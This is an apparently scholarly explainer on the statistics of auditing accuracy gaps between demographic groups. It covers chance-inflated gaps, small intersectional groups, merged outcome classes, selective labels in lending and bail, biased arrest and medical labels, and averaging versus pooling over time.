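With more than two groups, an auditor picks the highest and lowest accuracies after seeing them all. The highest is probably above that group's true accuracy by chance, and the lowest is probably below, so the observed gap tends to exceed the true one. If a system is 85% accurate for everyone and an auditor divides the same sample of 1,000 people into more and more groups, the observed gap will tend to grow even though the true gap is zero.

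| Groups | Members of each | Expected gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 6 points |
| 10 | 100 | 11 points |
| 20 | 50 | 19 points |

With ten groups of 100, a measured gap of 11 points is expected even if the system is equally accurate for every group. Chance alone would produce a gap above about 16 points only one time in twenty. For real data, an auditor can find the corresponding figures by randomly shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the gap each time.

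Fairlearn's guide warns that the more groups an auditor tests separately, the more likely at least one is to fail by chance. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. All six summary measures they studied, including the highest value minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, and the variance, overstated the true differences between groups. This can mislead someone comparing two characteristics. If a system's accuracy varies equally by age and by language, but the data contain 15 age groups and 40 languages, the language gap will usually look larger.

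One cannot correct the gap by subtracting the figure expected by chance, because the bias depends on the true differences. Two groups of 100 with equal accuracies of 85% show an average gap of 4 points, but if their true accuracies were 15 points apart, the bias would almost disappear. The variance is easier to correct, because sampling adds a known amount to it. Lum and colleagues use

corrected variance = V − (1/K) Σ aₖ(1 − aₖ)/nₖ,

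where V is the variance of the K observed group accuracies, and aₖ and nₖ are the accuracy and size of group k. The subtracted term is the average squared standard error. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose ten groups of 100 have 80, 81, 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87, 89 and 90 correct predictions. The gap between the highest and lowest accuracy is 10 points. The variance of the observed accuracies, V, is 10.2 squared points, and the average squared standard error is 12.7. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the corrected variance is set to zero. If the counts are instead 70, 76, 80, 83, 86, 88, 89, 91, 93 and 94, V is 60.2 and the average squared standard error is 12.2. The corrected variance is then 48.0, so the estimated standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies is about 7 points.

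To put an interval around this estimate, one might use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples with replacement from the existing one and recalculates the result. But the observed accuracies already contain sampling error, and each new draw adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore make a larger correction within each bootstrap sample, replacing a(1 − a)/n with

2a(1 − a)/n − a(1 − a)/n²,

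where a is now the accuracy in the bootstrap sample. They tested the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| True accuracies | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
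| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test set. For true positive rates, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero, suggesting a real difference by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

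*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) compares each group's accuracy with everyone else's and counts only the part of the difference that sampling error cannot explain, which it calls the "significant excess". If the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, the excess is zero. Otherwise, it is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. An auditor can average the excess over all groups or look at each one. In the earlier example of 900 out of 1,000 and 85 out of 100, the interval includes zero, so the excess is zero. If the smaller group also had 1,000 members and its accuracy were still 85%, the interval would run from 2.1 to 7.9 points and the excess would be 2.1 points.

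A score of zero can therefore mean that a group is well served or that the auditor has too little data about it. The measure also fails a test from Himmelreich and colleagues, who say a fairness metric should not make a system look less fair merely because someone collected more data. In the example, more data raises the score from 0 to 2.1 points even though the accuracies stay the same. Adding groups too small for a gap to be detected also lowers the average score. An auditor who uses this score should publish the group sizes and intervals with it.

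The gap uses only the highest and lowest group accuracies, while other summaries use every group's. In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) recommend the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and the PQ index, which compares two ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers. Both are zero when all groups have the same accuracy, but they can disagree about whether a change makes the groups more equal. If three groups have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, and the middle one rises to 90%, the Gini index falls from 0.087 to 0.083, but the PQ index (with its parameters set to 1 and 2) rises from 0.013 to 0.015. Sampling error makes equal groups look unequal, so these indices also need to be checked against chance.

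### Small and intersecting groups

Combining characteristics quickly produces small groups. Herlihy and colleagues describe a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Dividing the patients by gender, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 members. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three two-valued characteristics, one three-valued characteristic, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. These make 2,592 groups, so a sample of 5,000 would average about two people per group. A group of one person has an accuracy of either 0 or 100%, so if every group had one member, the gap would be 100 points for any system that got at least one prediction right and one wrong.

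Auditors often leave out the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Herlihy and colleagues object that this can hide harm to the people an intersectional audit is supposed to protect. Kearns and colleagues instead keep every group but multiply its difference from the overall figure by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a difference of 100 percentage points would pass.

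The weighting can also discourage data collection, because collecting more data from a group can make an unchanged system look less fair. Suppose accuracy is 15% in a group and 85% overall, and the group makes up 1% of the data. Its weighted difference is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the auditor collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the weighted difference rises to 0.14, which is twenty times as large.

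Himmelreich and colleagues suggest checking whether every group reaches a minimum accuracy, c. Their "optimist" presumes that the system is fair and rejects it only if the data show that some group falls below c. Their "pessimist" accepts the system only if the data show that every group is above c. Both use an interval that extends 1.64 standard errors on either side of the observed accuracy; the optimist compares its upper end with c, and the pessimist its lower end. For the group with 85 correct predictions out of 100, the interval runs from 79% to 91%. If c is 80%, the optimist accepts the system and the pessimist does not. The pessimist's rule gives a developer who expects to pass a reason to collect more data, because the lower end of the interval usually rises as a group's sample grows. Both rules test only whether each group's accuracy is high enough, so a system can pass and still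 have a large accuracy gap between groups.

To estimate a small group's accuracy more precisely, one can borrow information from other groups. A simple version, known as empirical Bayes, moves each group's observed accuracy towards an average for all groups:

estimate = average + τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) × (observed accuracy − average).

Here τ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies, and σ²/n is the sampling variance for a group of size n. The auditor estimates both from the data. Suppose the average accuracy is 85%, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and σ² is 0.85 × 0.15. A group with 3 correct predictions out of 6 has an observed accuracy of 50%, but its estimate is 81% because a sample of six gives little information about the group. With 300 correct out of 600, the estimate is 53%.

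Herlihy and colleagues go further with "structured regression", which predicts each group's accuracy from its individual characteristics, such as being female or over 80, from the exact combination of those characteristics, and from averages of other information, such as previous hospital visits. A penalty pushes each feature's contribution towards zero unless the data support it. The model returns the ordinary group accuracies if there is no penalty, and the same figure for every group if the penalty is very large. The method chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing how well each setting predicts held-out data.

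To test structured regression, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true figures, and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. A system predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Structured regression and empirical Bayes both came much closer to the true values than the ordinary method, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, where structured regression tended to do best. Structured regression also produced reliable confidence intervals up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones. The researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for empirical Bayes.

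The same regression can help explain patterns in accuracy. In the diabetes data, accuracy still varied with race, age and gender after adjusting for the clinical information (p = 0.005). The test detected no variation in false negative rates, but Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and do not treat it as evidence that the rates are equal.

Borrowing information from other groups biases the estimate when a group really is unusual. If a system fails for elderly Hispanic women in a way it does not fail for elderly people, Hispanic people or women in general, these methods will pull the estimate towards the better results of the other groups. An auditor should therefore report the raw counts beside the adjusted estimate, and collect more cases if the two imply very different accuracy.

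### More than two possible outcomes

The procedure and the code stay the same when there are more than two possible outcomes. But an auditor should check what a ready-made function calculates, because "overall accuracy equality" can also refer to Purificato and colleagues' sum of the shares of correct predictions for each answer. Grazioso and colleagues advise against that sum because it hides which answer is unreliable for which group, and they prefer to compare the share for each answer separately.

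Many auditing tools handle only two outcomes, so auditors often choose one class and merge the rest. In November 2026, Grazioso and colleagues tested how this affects the results. They trained random forests on two datasets and measured the accuracy gap in three ways. The first kept all the classes. The second used the same predictions but merged the classes before scoring. The third merged the classes before training, so the model learned to predict only two outcomes. In each case, they divided the data into ten parts, tested each part with a model trained on the other nine, and averaged the ten gaps.

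One dataset was the three-class version of the Adult data, and the other recorded whether university students dropped out, graduated or remained enrolled. Grazioso and colleagues divided the students into four groups by gender and international status.

| Class compared with the rest | All classes kept | Merged after prediction | Merged before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex: low income, less education | 0.0368 | 0.0163 | 0.0184 |
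| Adult, by sex: low income, more education | 0.0368 | 0.0375 | 0.0349 |
| Adult, by sex: high income | 0.0368 | 0.1248 | 0.1240 |
| Students, by gender and international status: dropout | 0.2428 | 0.1805 | 0.1651 |
| Students, by gender and international status: enrolled | 0.2428 | 0.2808 | 0.4037 |
| Students, by gender and international status: graduate | 0.2428 | 0.1743 | 0.3421 |

The gap can grow or shrink. In the Adult data, merging the two low-income classes before training raises it from 3.7 points to 12.4, while singling out low earners with less education halves it.

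Merging classes after prediction raises each group's accuracy by the share of its members for whom the model had confused the merged classes. The gap between men and women grew from 3.7 points to 12.5, so that share must differ between them by at least 8.8 points. The three-class gap was small partly because mistakes about education offset mistakes about income.

Merging before training also changes the predictions. Only 18% of the students were still enrolled, and the two-way model correctly classified 42% of them and 92% of the others. Its accuracy for a group therefore depends heavily on the share of members still enrolled. If those rates applied to every group, accuracy would be 87% in a group with 10% still enrolled and 72% in a group with 40%.

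The student figures are much less reliable than the Adult ones. About 30 of the 4,424 students (0.68%) are international men, so each of the ten parts contains about three of them, while each part of the Adult data contains more than a thousand women. Even if the three-class model were 77% accurate for all four student groups, matching its overall rate, chance would produce an average gap of 25 to 30 points with groups this small. The observed gap of 24 points is therefore no evidence of a real difference. The 40-point gap after merging is harder to explain by chance alone, but it depends on the same few students.

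Grazioso and colleagues conclude that an auditor should measure fairness on all the classes when a system distinguishes more than two. But if an organisation uses only part of the answer, such as whether income is high, the auditor should score the merged classes, because they describe the organisation's decision better. The EU's AI Act specifies neither the outcome categories nor the measure of bias, so a provider might formally meet its legal duty by testing a two-class version of a system that gives three or more answers.

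## Estimating accuracy when some outcomes are never seen

A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions select which outcomes, or "labels", anyone sees. It also arises when a judge keeps a defendant in jail. A real lender sees only two of the four cells in the running example's confusion matrix, the two for approved applicants. It cannot count its correct rejections, so it does not know the supply in accuracy parity. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it needs only the numbers of approvals and applicants.

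D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a company that was considering machine learning for small loans. When the system would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, the repayment records showed who was right. But when it would have approved someone they had rejected, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made.

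### Counting only approved applicants

The simplest response is to leave the rejected applicants out, but this changes the criterion. Accuracy among approved applicants is the share who repay, and requiring that share to be equal across groups is predictive parity.

In the running example, an auditor who looked only at approved applicants would report an accuracy of 71% for group A and 100% for group B, a gap of 29 points, although accuracy parity holds. The auditor could also miss a real gap, as in the earlier example of predictive parity, where the approved applicants show no gap although the groups' accuracies differ by 20 points.

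Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap in the whole population. Equal opportunity is even less informative when measured on approved applicants. Everyone in that data who would repay got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group, whatever the lender does.

### The range of possible accuracies

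An auditor who assumes nothing about the rejected applicants can still calculate the lowest and highest accuracy each group could have. Accuracy is lowest if every rejection was a mistake and highest if every rejection was correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 50 | 30 |
| Approved and defaulted | 20 | 0 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 30 | 70 |
| Lowest possible accuracy | 50% | 30% |
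| Highest possible accuracy | 80% | 100% |

The accuracy gap could range from 50 points in favour of group A to 50 points in favour of group B. The width of this range is the sum of the two groups' rejection rates, so a lender that rejects few people can learn much more about its accuracy than a selective one.

The missing information comes down to one number per group. Correct rejections are all the would-be defaulters minus those the lender approved, so

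accuracy = share approved who repay − share approved who default + default rate of the whole group.

For group A this is 50% − 20% + 50% = 80%. The lender knows the first two terms. If it had a reliable estimate of how many applicants in each group would default, it could calculate each group's accuracy without knowing which rejected applicants would have defaulted.

The same identity explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour describes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applications to loan officers who work with or without AI advice. Apart from chance, the default rate among all applicants is the same in both arms, so it cancels when we subtract one accuracy from the other. If officers with advice make 45 good loans and 10 bad ones per 100 applicants, and officers without it make 40 and 12, the advice has raised accuracy by (45 − 10) − (40 − 12) = 7 percentage points.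 Repeating the calculation for each group would show whether the advice narrowed or widened the accuracy gap, but not how large the gap is.

An AI system that has only been tested on past cases is harder to compare with the officers. If both would reject an applicant, they are either both right or both wrong, so the difference in their accuracy is unaffected. But if the officers rejected an applicant whom the system would approve, one of them is right and the other is wrong, and the data don't show which. If such applicants make up 10% of a group, the change in that group's accuracy can only be narrowed to a range 20 points wide.

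### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to narrow such ranges through "reject inference", which means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, and Valdrighi and colleagues work out how it can distort a measured accuracy gap.

In this scheme, an auditor uses the real outcome, Y, for everyone the lender approved and a second model's prediction, F, for everyone the lender rejected. Let r be a group's rejection rate and e the average of F − Y among its rejected members. If the model predicts that 20% of these rejected members would repay when 30% would, e is −0.1.

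A rejection is correct when the outcome is 0. The true share of a group that the lender correctly rejects is therefore r × (1 − average Y), where the average covers the rejected members. The auditor instead calculates r × (1 − average F). The second figure minus the first is −r × e, and nothing else in the group's accuracy depends on the guesses, so

observed accuracy = true accuracy − r × e.

Subtracting the result for group 0 from the result for group 1 gives

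observed gap = true gap − (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀).

The gap here is negative when group 1 has the lower accuracy. The next table applies the formula to 100 applicants in each group, with r₁ = 0.6, e₁ = −0.1, r₀ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 34 | 68 |
| Approved and defaulted | 6 | 12 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 18 | 6 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 42 | 14 |
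| True accuracy | 76% | 82% |
| Rejected, would have repaid according to the model | 12 | 6 |
| Observed accuracy | 82% | 82% |

The model misclassifies six creditworthy people in group 1 as defaulters, so the auditor counts their wrongful rejections as correct. The accuracy gap then appears to be zero when it is actually −6 points.

Because e is an average, a group's estimated accuracy can be correct even if the model is wrong about some people. For example, e is zero if the model mistakes five repayers for defaulters and five defaulters for repayers in the same group. But a model that is equally biased in both groups can still create a gap between them. With e = −0.1 in each group above, observed accuracy would be 6 points too high in group 1 but only 2 points too high in group 0, because the lender rejects fewer people in group 0.

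The worst choice of second model is the model that made the decisions. It predicted that every rejected applicant would default, so filling in the missing outcomes with its predictions would count every rejection as correct. Groups A and B would then have accuracies of 80% and 100%, the highest values in their ranges.

### Bounding the error among rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues show that the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the observed gap and the distortion, r₁e₁ − r₀e₀, are each at most ω/2 in absolute value. This works because the true gap is the sum of the two. For a tolerance of 5 points, each can be at most 2.5. In the table above, the observed gap is well within that limit, but the distortion is 6 points.

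An auditor can't calculate e directly, since it depends on the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected ones. Suppose three quarters of a group's rejected applicants have low credit scores and the rest have medium ones, while the proportions are reversed among its approved applicants. For the approved applicants, the model underestimates repayment by 12 percentage points at low scores and by 4 at medium scores, so its unweighted average error is −6 points. Giving low scorers a weight of 3 and medium scorers a weight of 1/3 matches the mix of scores among rejected applicants and changes the average error to −10 points.

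They add a safety margin to this estimate to get an upper bound on e. The margin grows as approved and rejected applicants become less alike, and shrinks as the lender approves more people. Their final conditions require the observed gap to be at most ω/2, and the sizes of the two groups' bounds, each multiplied by that group's rejection rate, to add up to at most ω/2.

The last step is flawed because an upper bound on e does not limit how far below zero e can lie, and in the example above a negative e hid the gap. If the true error is −0.1 and the upper bound is 0.02, the condition treats the error as at most 0.02 in size. An auditor therefore also needs a lower bound, which the same method should provide if applied to Y − F.

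The method also needs what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant the lender might now reject must have had some chance of approval in the past. If a lender has never approved anyone with a score below 500, no weighting of its past borrowers can show how such people repay. The lender can address this through exploration, which means approving some doubtful applicants partly to find out whether they repay. This costs the lender money and can leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. In a bail court, exploration means releasing people the judge would otherwise have detained, and Valdrighi and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible where the stakes are high. Sometimes existing differences between decision-makers can be used instead. Valdrighi and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and colleagues that uses the cases of lenient decision-makers to estimate the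 outcomes that stricter ones never see.

Even with overlap, the weighting works only if approved and rejected people with the same recorded features would repay at the same rate. D'Amour points out that human decision-makers may rely on "intangibles" that nobody records. For example, a loan officer who rejects some low scorers after a bad interview may be rejecting the ones least likely to repay. The repayment rate among low scorers who got loans would then overstate the rate for the rest. This is less of a problem for a lender that fully automates its decisions, because it knows every input to them.

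### A simulated bail court

Valdrighi and colleagues turned their conditions into an algorithm called SELLF. It learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, with one penalty when the observed gap exceeds ω/2 and another when the people it rejects become too unlike those it has accepted. They tested it with accuracy parity in a simulated bail court built from the COMPAS data. A decision-maker sees a defendant's age and number of prior offences, then chooses jail or bail. It must grant bail to find out whether the defendant would reoffend. Each reoffence on bail adds to the defendant's record.

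The decision-maker starts with a balance of 1,000. It gains 0.1 for each person released on bail who does not reoffend and loses 0.9 for each who does. Its balance does not change when it chooses jail. The gaps below are the true gaps between African American and Caucasian defendants, averaged over time. The target was 0.05.

| Algorithm | Accuracy gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which only maximises reward | 0.09 | 999 |
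| POCAR, which also penalises a gap among people granted bail | 0.06 | 839 |
| POCAR with access to every true outcome | 0.08 | 920 |
| FOCOPS, which maximises reward under a limit on the gap | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| ELBERT | 0.12 | 758 |
| SELLF | 0.05 | 991 |
| SELLF, semi-stochastic | 0.02 | 956 |

Xu and colleagues built the ELBERT algorithm on their supply and demand ratios. Because it cannot handle missing outcomes, Valdrighi and colleagues had it count supply and demand only among people granted bail for this test. This pushed it towards predictive parity, but the table reports accuracy parity. The 12-point gap is the result of applying ELBERT only to accepted people, so it is not evidence of how the algorithm performs with complete outcomes.

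The FOCOPS result has a simpler explanation. The algorithm's balance was exactly 1,000 in every run, which suggests that it sent everyone to jail. Its accuracy in each group would then be the share of that group who would reoffend, and those shares differ by about 13 points in the simulation.

SELLF met the target and lost only 9 units of reward. The semi-stochastic version, which never accepts anyone whose calculated chance of acceptance is below 25%, had an even smaller gap, but its rule breaks the overlap assumption. The version of POCAR that was given every true outcome did worse than SELLF, so missing outcomes can't explain all the differences between algorithms. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and ran it ten times, so the results don't show how much retraining might change the ranking.

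In a lending simulation with the same criterion, SELLF had a gap of 0.07, larger than PPO's 0.04. PPO ignores fairness, but a lender profits by approving people who repay and rejecting people who default, so pursuing profit already raises accuracy in both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that SELLF explored too much, approving too many people who would default in order to keep its estimates reliable. When they strengthened the penalty for unlike populations further, the observed and true gaps nearly coincided, but the true gap was the largest of all the settings they tried.

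### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Sometimes everyone has a recorded outcome, but some of the records are wrong. The "true" outcomes in the bail simulation have this weakness, because the underlying data count a person as reoffending only if the authorities find out. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, study how "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being arrested, could change the results of a fairness audit. For simplicity, they assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit.

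Each hidden recidivist whom the tool scored as low risk looks like a correct prediction but is an error. Each one whom it scored as high risk looks like an error but is correct. Hence

true accuracy = recorded accuracy + share hidden and scored high − share hidden and scored low.

Suppose a tool has a recorded accuracy of 80% in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, every reoffence leads to an arrest. In the second, 10 people reoffend without being arrested. The tool scored 8 of them as low risk and 2 as high risk.

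| Second group | According to arrests | In truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, scored high risk | 30 | 32 |
| Reoffended, scored low risk | 10 | 18 |
| Did not reoffend, scored high risk | 10 | 8 |
| Did not reoffend, scored low risk | 50 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% |

The audit finds accuracy parity, but the true gap is 6 percentage points. If the tool had instead scored 8 of the 10 as high risk, true accuracy in the second group would be 86%, and the gap would reverse.

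Small numbers of hidden recidivists can matter in real data too. In the Broward County data, COMPAS has a recorded accuracy of 67% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants. If the record for Black defendants were complete but 5% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, accuracy for white defendants could be anywhere from 62% to 72%. If 78 of the 2,454 white defendants were hidden recidivists with low scores, the gap would close. Fogliato and colleagues apply the same 5% assumption to the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. The recorded AUC is about 0.69 in both groups, but the true figure for white defendants could be between 0.63 and 0.76.

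These ranges don't show how likely each possible value is. The record for Black defendants is also incomplete. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence of how the two records differ. They studied violent offences reported to the police in 16 American states from 2007 to 2016, each with one offender and one victim.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
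|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| All of these | 56% | 42% |

For these crimes, the records miss more Black offenders than white ones, largely because of where the offences took place. In Memphis, 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26% of cases led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of offenders were Black, and 54% of cases led to an arrest. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. Drug crimes show the opposite pattern. The earlier paper by Fogliato and colleagues reports survey evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. An auditor can't apply one correction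 to all arrest data, because even the direction of the correction depends on the crime.

When developers use medical records and define a disease by a laboratory test, they commonly record untested patients as not having it, so some missing outcomes become wrong ones. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white emergency patients of the same age and sex, with the same complaint and the same urgency score. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. They ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, for 17.2% of the white patients and 19.3% of the Black patients. If a system correctly flags an untested patient as infected, its prediction is counted as wrong, and this can happen more often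 in the group that doctors test less.

A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong outcome. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* revisits a case, documented by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which an algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need. Checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this, because the cost records were correct.

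Scoring the same predictions against both ordinary labels and better ones shows how much faulty outcomes affect a gap. Researchers have done this with systems that outline structures in medical images, measuring overlap rather than the share of correct answers. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), the gap between younger and older patients was 0.056 against lower-quality labels and 0.040 against the best ones, so the poorer labels exaggerated it by 40%. *False Confidence* (2026) found a different distortion in images of the neck. None of 63 tests detected a significant difference between groups when experts had drawn the reference outlines, but 11 did when another AI model had drawn them, even though the gaps were smaller. The two models agreed so closely that little random variation remained, so even slight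 differences by age became statistically significant.

Without better labels for at least some cases, an auditor has little evidence to work with. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, look for suspect labels by finding places where a model confidently disagrees with them, then compare how often this happens in each group. They caution that the disagreements may also come from the model's own systematic errors. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that the recorded data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Telling the two apart usually takes outside evidence, such as a second opinion from specialists on a random sample of each group's cases.

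## Following group accuracy over time

Most systems make predictions month after month, and the number of people they serve from each group changes over time. An auditor who wants one figure for a whole year can compare the groups' accuracies in each month and average the gaps. Alternatively, the auditor can add up each group's correct predictions and members across the months, divide the first total by the second, and compare the resulting accuracies. The two methods can give very different answers, even when every outcome is recorded.

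### Averaging gaps or pooling counts

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool works well in month 1, but a faulty scanner makes it much less accurate in month 2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in month 1 | 90/100 (90%) | 9/10 (90%) |
| Correct in month 2 | 5/10 (50%) | 50/100 (50%) |
| Average of the two months | 70% | 70% |
| Both months pooled | 95/110 (86%) | 59/110 (54%) |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups in each month, so the average monthly gap is zero, but the pooled gap is 33 points. A group's pooled accuracy is the average of its monthly accuracies, weighted by how many of its members came each month. It is higher for group A because most of its members came in the month when the tool was more accurate, while most of group B came in the other month.

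The monthly comparison shows whether the tool worked equally well for people who came at the same time, so it is the right figure for judging the tool. Here it shows no difference. The pooled figure is the share of a group's members who got a correct diagnosis over the whole period, so it is the right one for judging what each group received. Fifteen patients in group A got a wrong diagnosis, against 51 in group B. Whether the hospital is responsible for that difference depends on why group B came when it did. If the hospital knew about the scanner when it invited group B's district for screening in month 2, the effect of that decision appears in the pooled gap but not in the monthly gaps.

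Pooling can also hide a gap. Suppose each group has 100 patients a month. Accuracy for group A is 90% in month 1 and 50% in month 2, while for group B it is 50% and then 90%. Both groups have a pooled accuracy of 70%, even though they differ by 40 points each month. Because the two gaps run in opposite directions, they cancel if the auditor averages them with their signs, so the auditor should average their absolute sizes. Pooling is easier to defend if the same people return each month, because a good month can then partly make up for a bad one. If each month brings different patients, a correct diagnosis in month 2 doesn't help someone misdiagnosed in month 1.

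Valdrighi and colleagues use a stricter alternative, limiting the gap in every period so that a small gap in one cannot offset a large gap in another. This requires enough data in each period. If a group has 10 predictions in a month and 5 are correct, the standard error of its accuracy is 16 percentage points, so the gap would often exceed a strict monthly limit by chance.

### The long-term benefit rate

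Xu and colleagues build pooling into a model of repeated decisions called a Markov decision process. Each step has a state, such as the credit scores of the current applicants. The decision-maker takes an action, such as approving or refusing a loan, and receives a reward, such as the bank's profit. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

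Their Supply-Demand Markov decision process adds two numbers for each group at each step, the group's supply S and its demand D. The long-term benefit rate of group g under a policy is

E[Σ γᵗ S_g(t)] / E[Σ γᵗ D_g(t)],

where E is the expected value and the sums run over all steps. With only one step it is the ordinary fairness ratio, and the bias is again the highest rate minus the lowest. For accuracy parity, the numerator is the discounted number of correct predictions and the denominator is the discounted number of members.

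The discount γ sets how much later periods count. In the hospital example, γ = 0.9 gives group A an accuracy of (90 + 4.5)/(100 + 9), or 87%, and group B (9 + 45)/(10 + 90), or 54%. With γ = 0.1 the rates are 90% and 70%, because the result then depends more on month 1, when the tool was equally accurate for both groups.

Xu and colleagues argue for pooling with the example of a bank that judges itself by demographic parity. At the first step, 1 blue applicant and 100 red applicants ask for loans, and the bank refuses them all. At the second step, 100 blue applicants and 1 red applicant ask, and the bank approves them all. The approval rates are equal at each step, so a measure that adds up the gaps step by step shows no bias. But over both steps the bank approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones, a difference of 98 percentage points.

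They also object that the step-by-step measure treats members of the same group unequally, which they call "temporal discrimination". Suppose the bank gives its one red approval to one of the 100 red applicants at the first step instead of the lone red applicant at the second. Red applicants still get one loan out of 101, but the groups' approval rates differ by 1 point at the first step and by 100 points at the second, so the measured bias is large. A bank that wanted a good score would favour the lone later applicant, because approving that person changes the step's red approval rate by 100 points, while approving one of the earlier applicants changes it by only 1. (Xu and colleagues write that the bank would favour the earlier applicants, but their own figures imply the reverse.) The same incentive arises with accuracy. One more correct diagnosis for group A raises its monthly accuracy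 by 1 point in month 1 and by 10 points in month 2, but it raises pooled accuracy by 0.9 points in either month.

This is a good argument against training a system to minimise the sum of the monthly gaps, but it is weaker as proof that the bank was biased. If the bank had run out of money at the first step and would have refused anyone, the 98-point difference comes from when people applied, and the step-by-step comparison describes the bank's conduct better.

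Discounting also makes the long-term benefit rate give earlier applicants more weight than later ones. With γ = 0.9, approving one of the earlier red applicants adds 1 to the group's supply, while approving the later one adds 0.9. The bias formulas in Xu and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by using undiscounted totals.

### Training a system to equalise the rates

Reinforcement learning normally works with sums over time, since the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. A ratio of two sums cannot be split up in this way, so the usual methods don't apply to it directly. Xu and colleagues get around this with the quotient rule from calculus. Write S and D for a group's expected total supply and demand, and ∇ for the gradient, which is the rate at which a quantity changes as the policy's parameters change. Then

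∇(S/D) = ∇S/D − S∇D/D².

Both ∇S and ∇D are gradients of ordinary sums, which existing methods can estimate.

The first term rewards extra supply and the second penalises extra demand. Group B in the hospital example has 59 correct predictions for 110 members.

| Change in group B | New accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong prediction becomes correct | 60/110 | +0.91 points |
| One more member, correct prediction | 60/111 | +0.42 points |
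| One more member, wrong prediction | 59/111 | −0.48 points |
| One member with a wrong prediction leaves | 59/109 | +0.49 points |

Losing a badly served patient improves the ratio slightly more than gaining a well-served one. Training a system on the ratio therefore rewards it for driving badly served patients away if its decisions can influence who comes.

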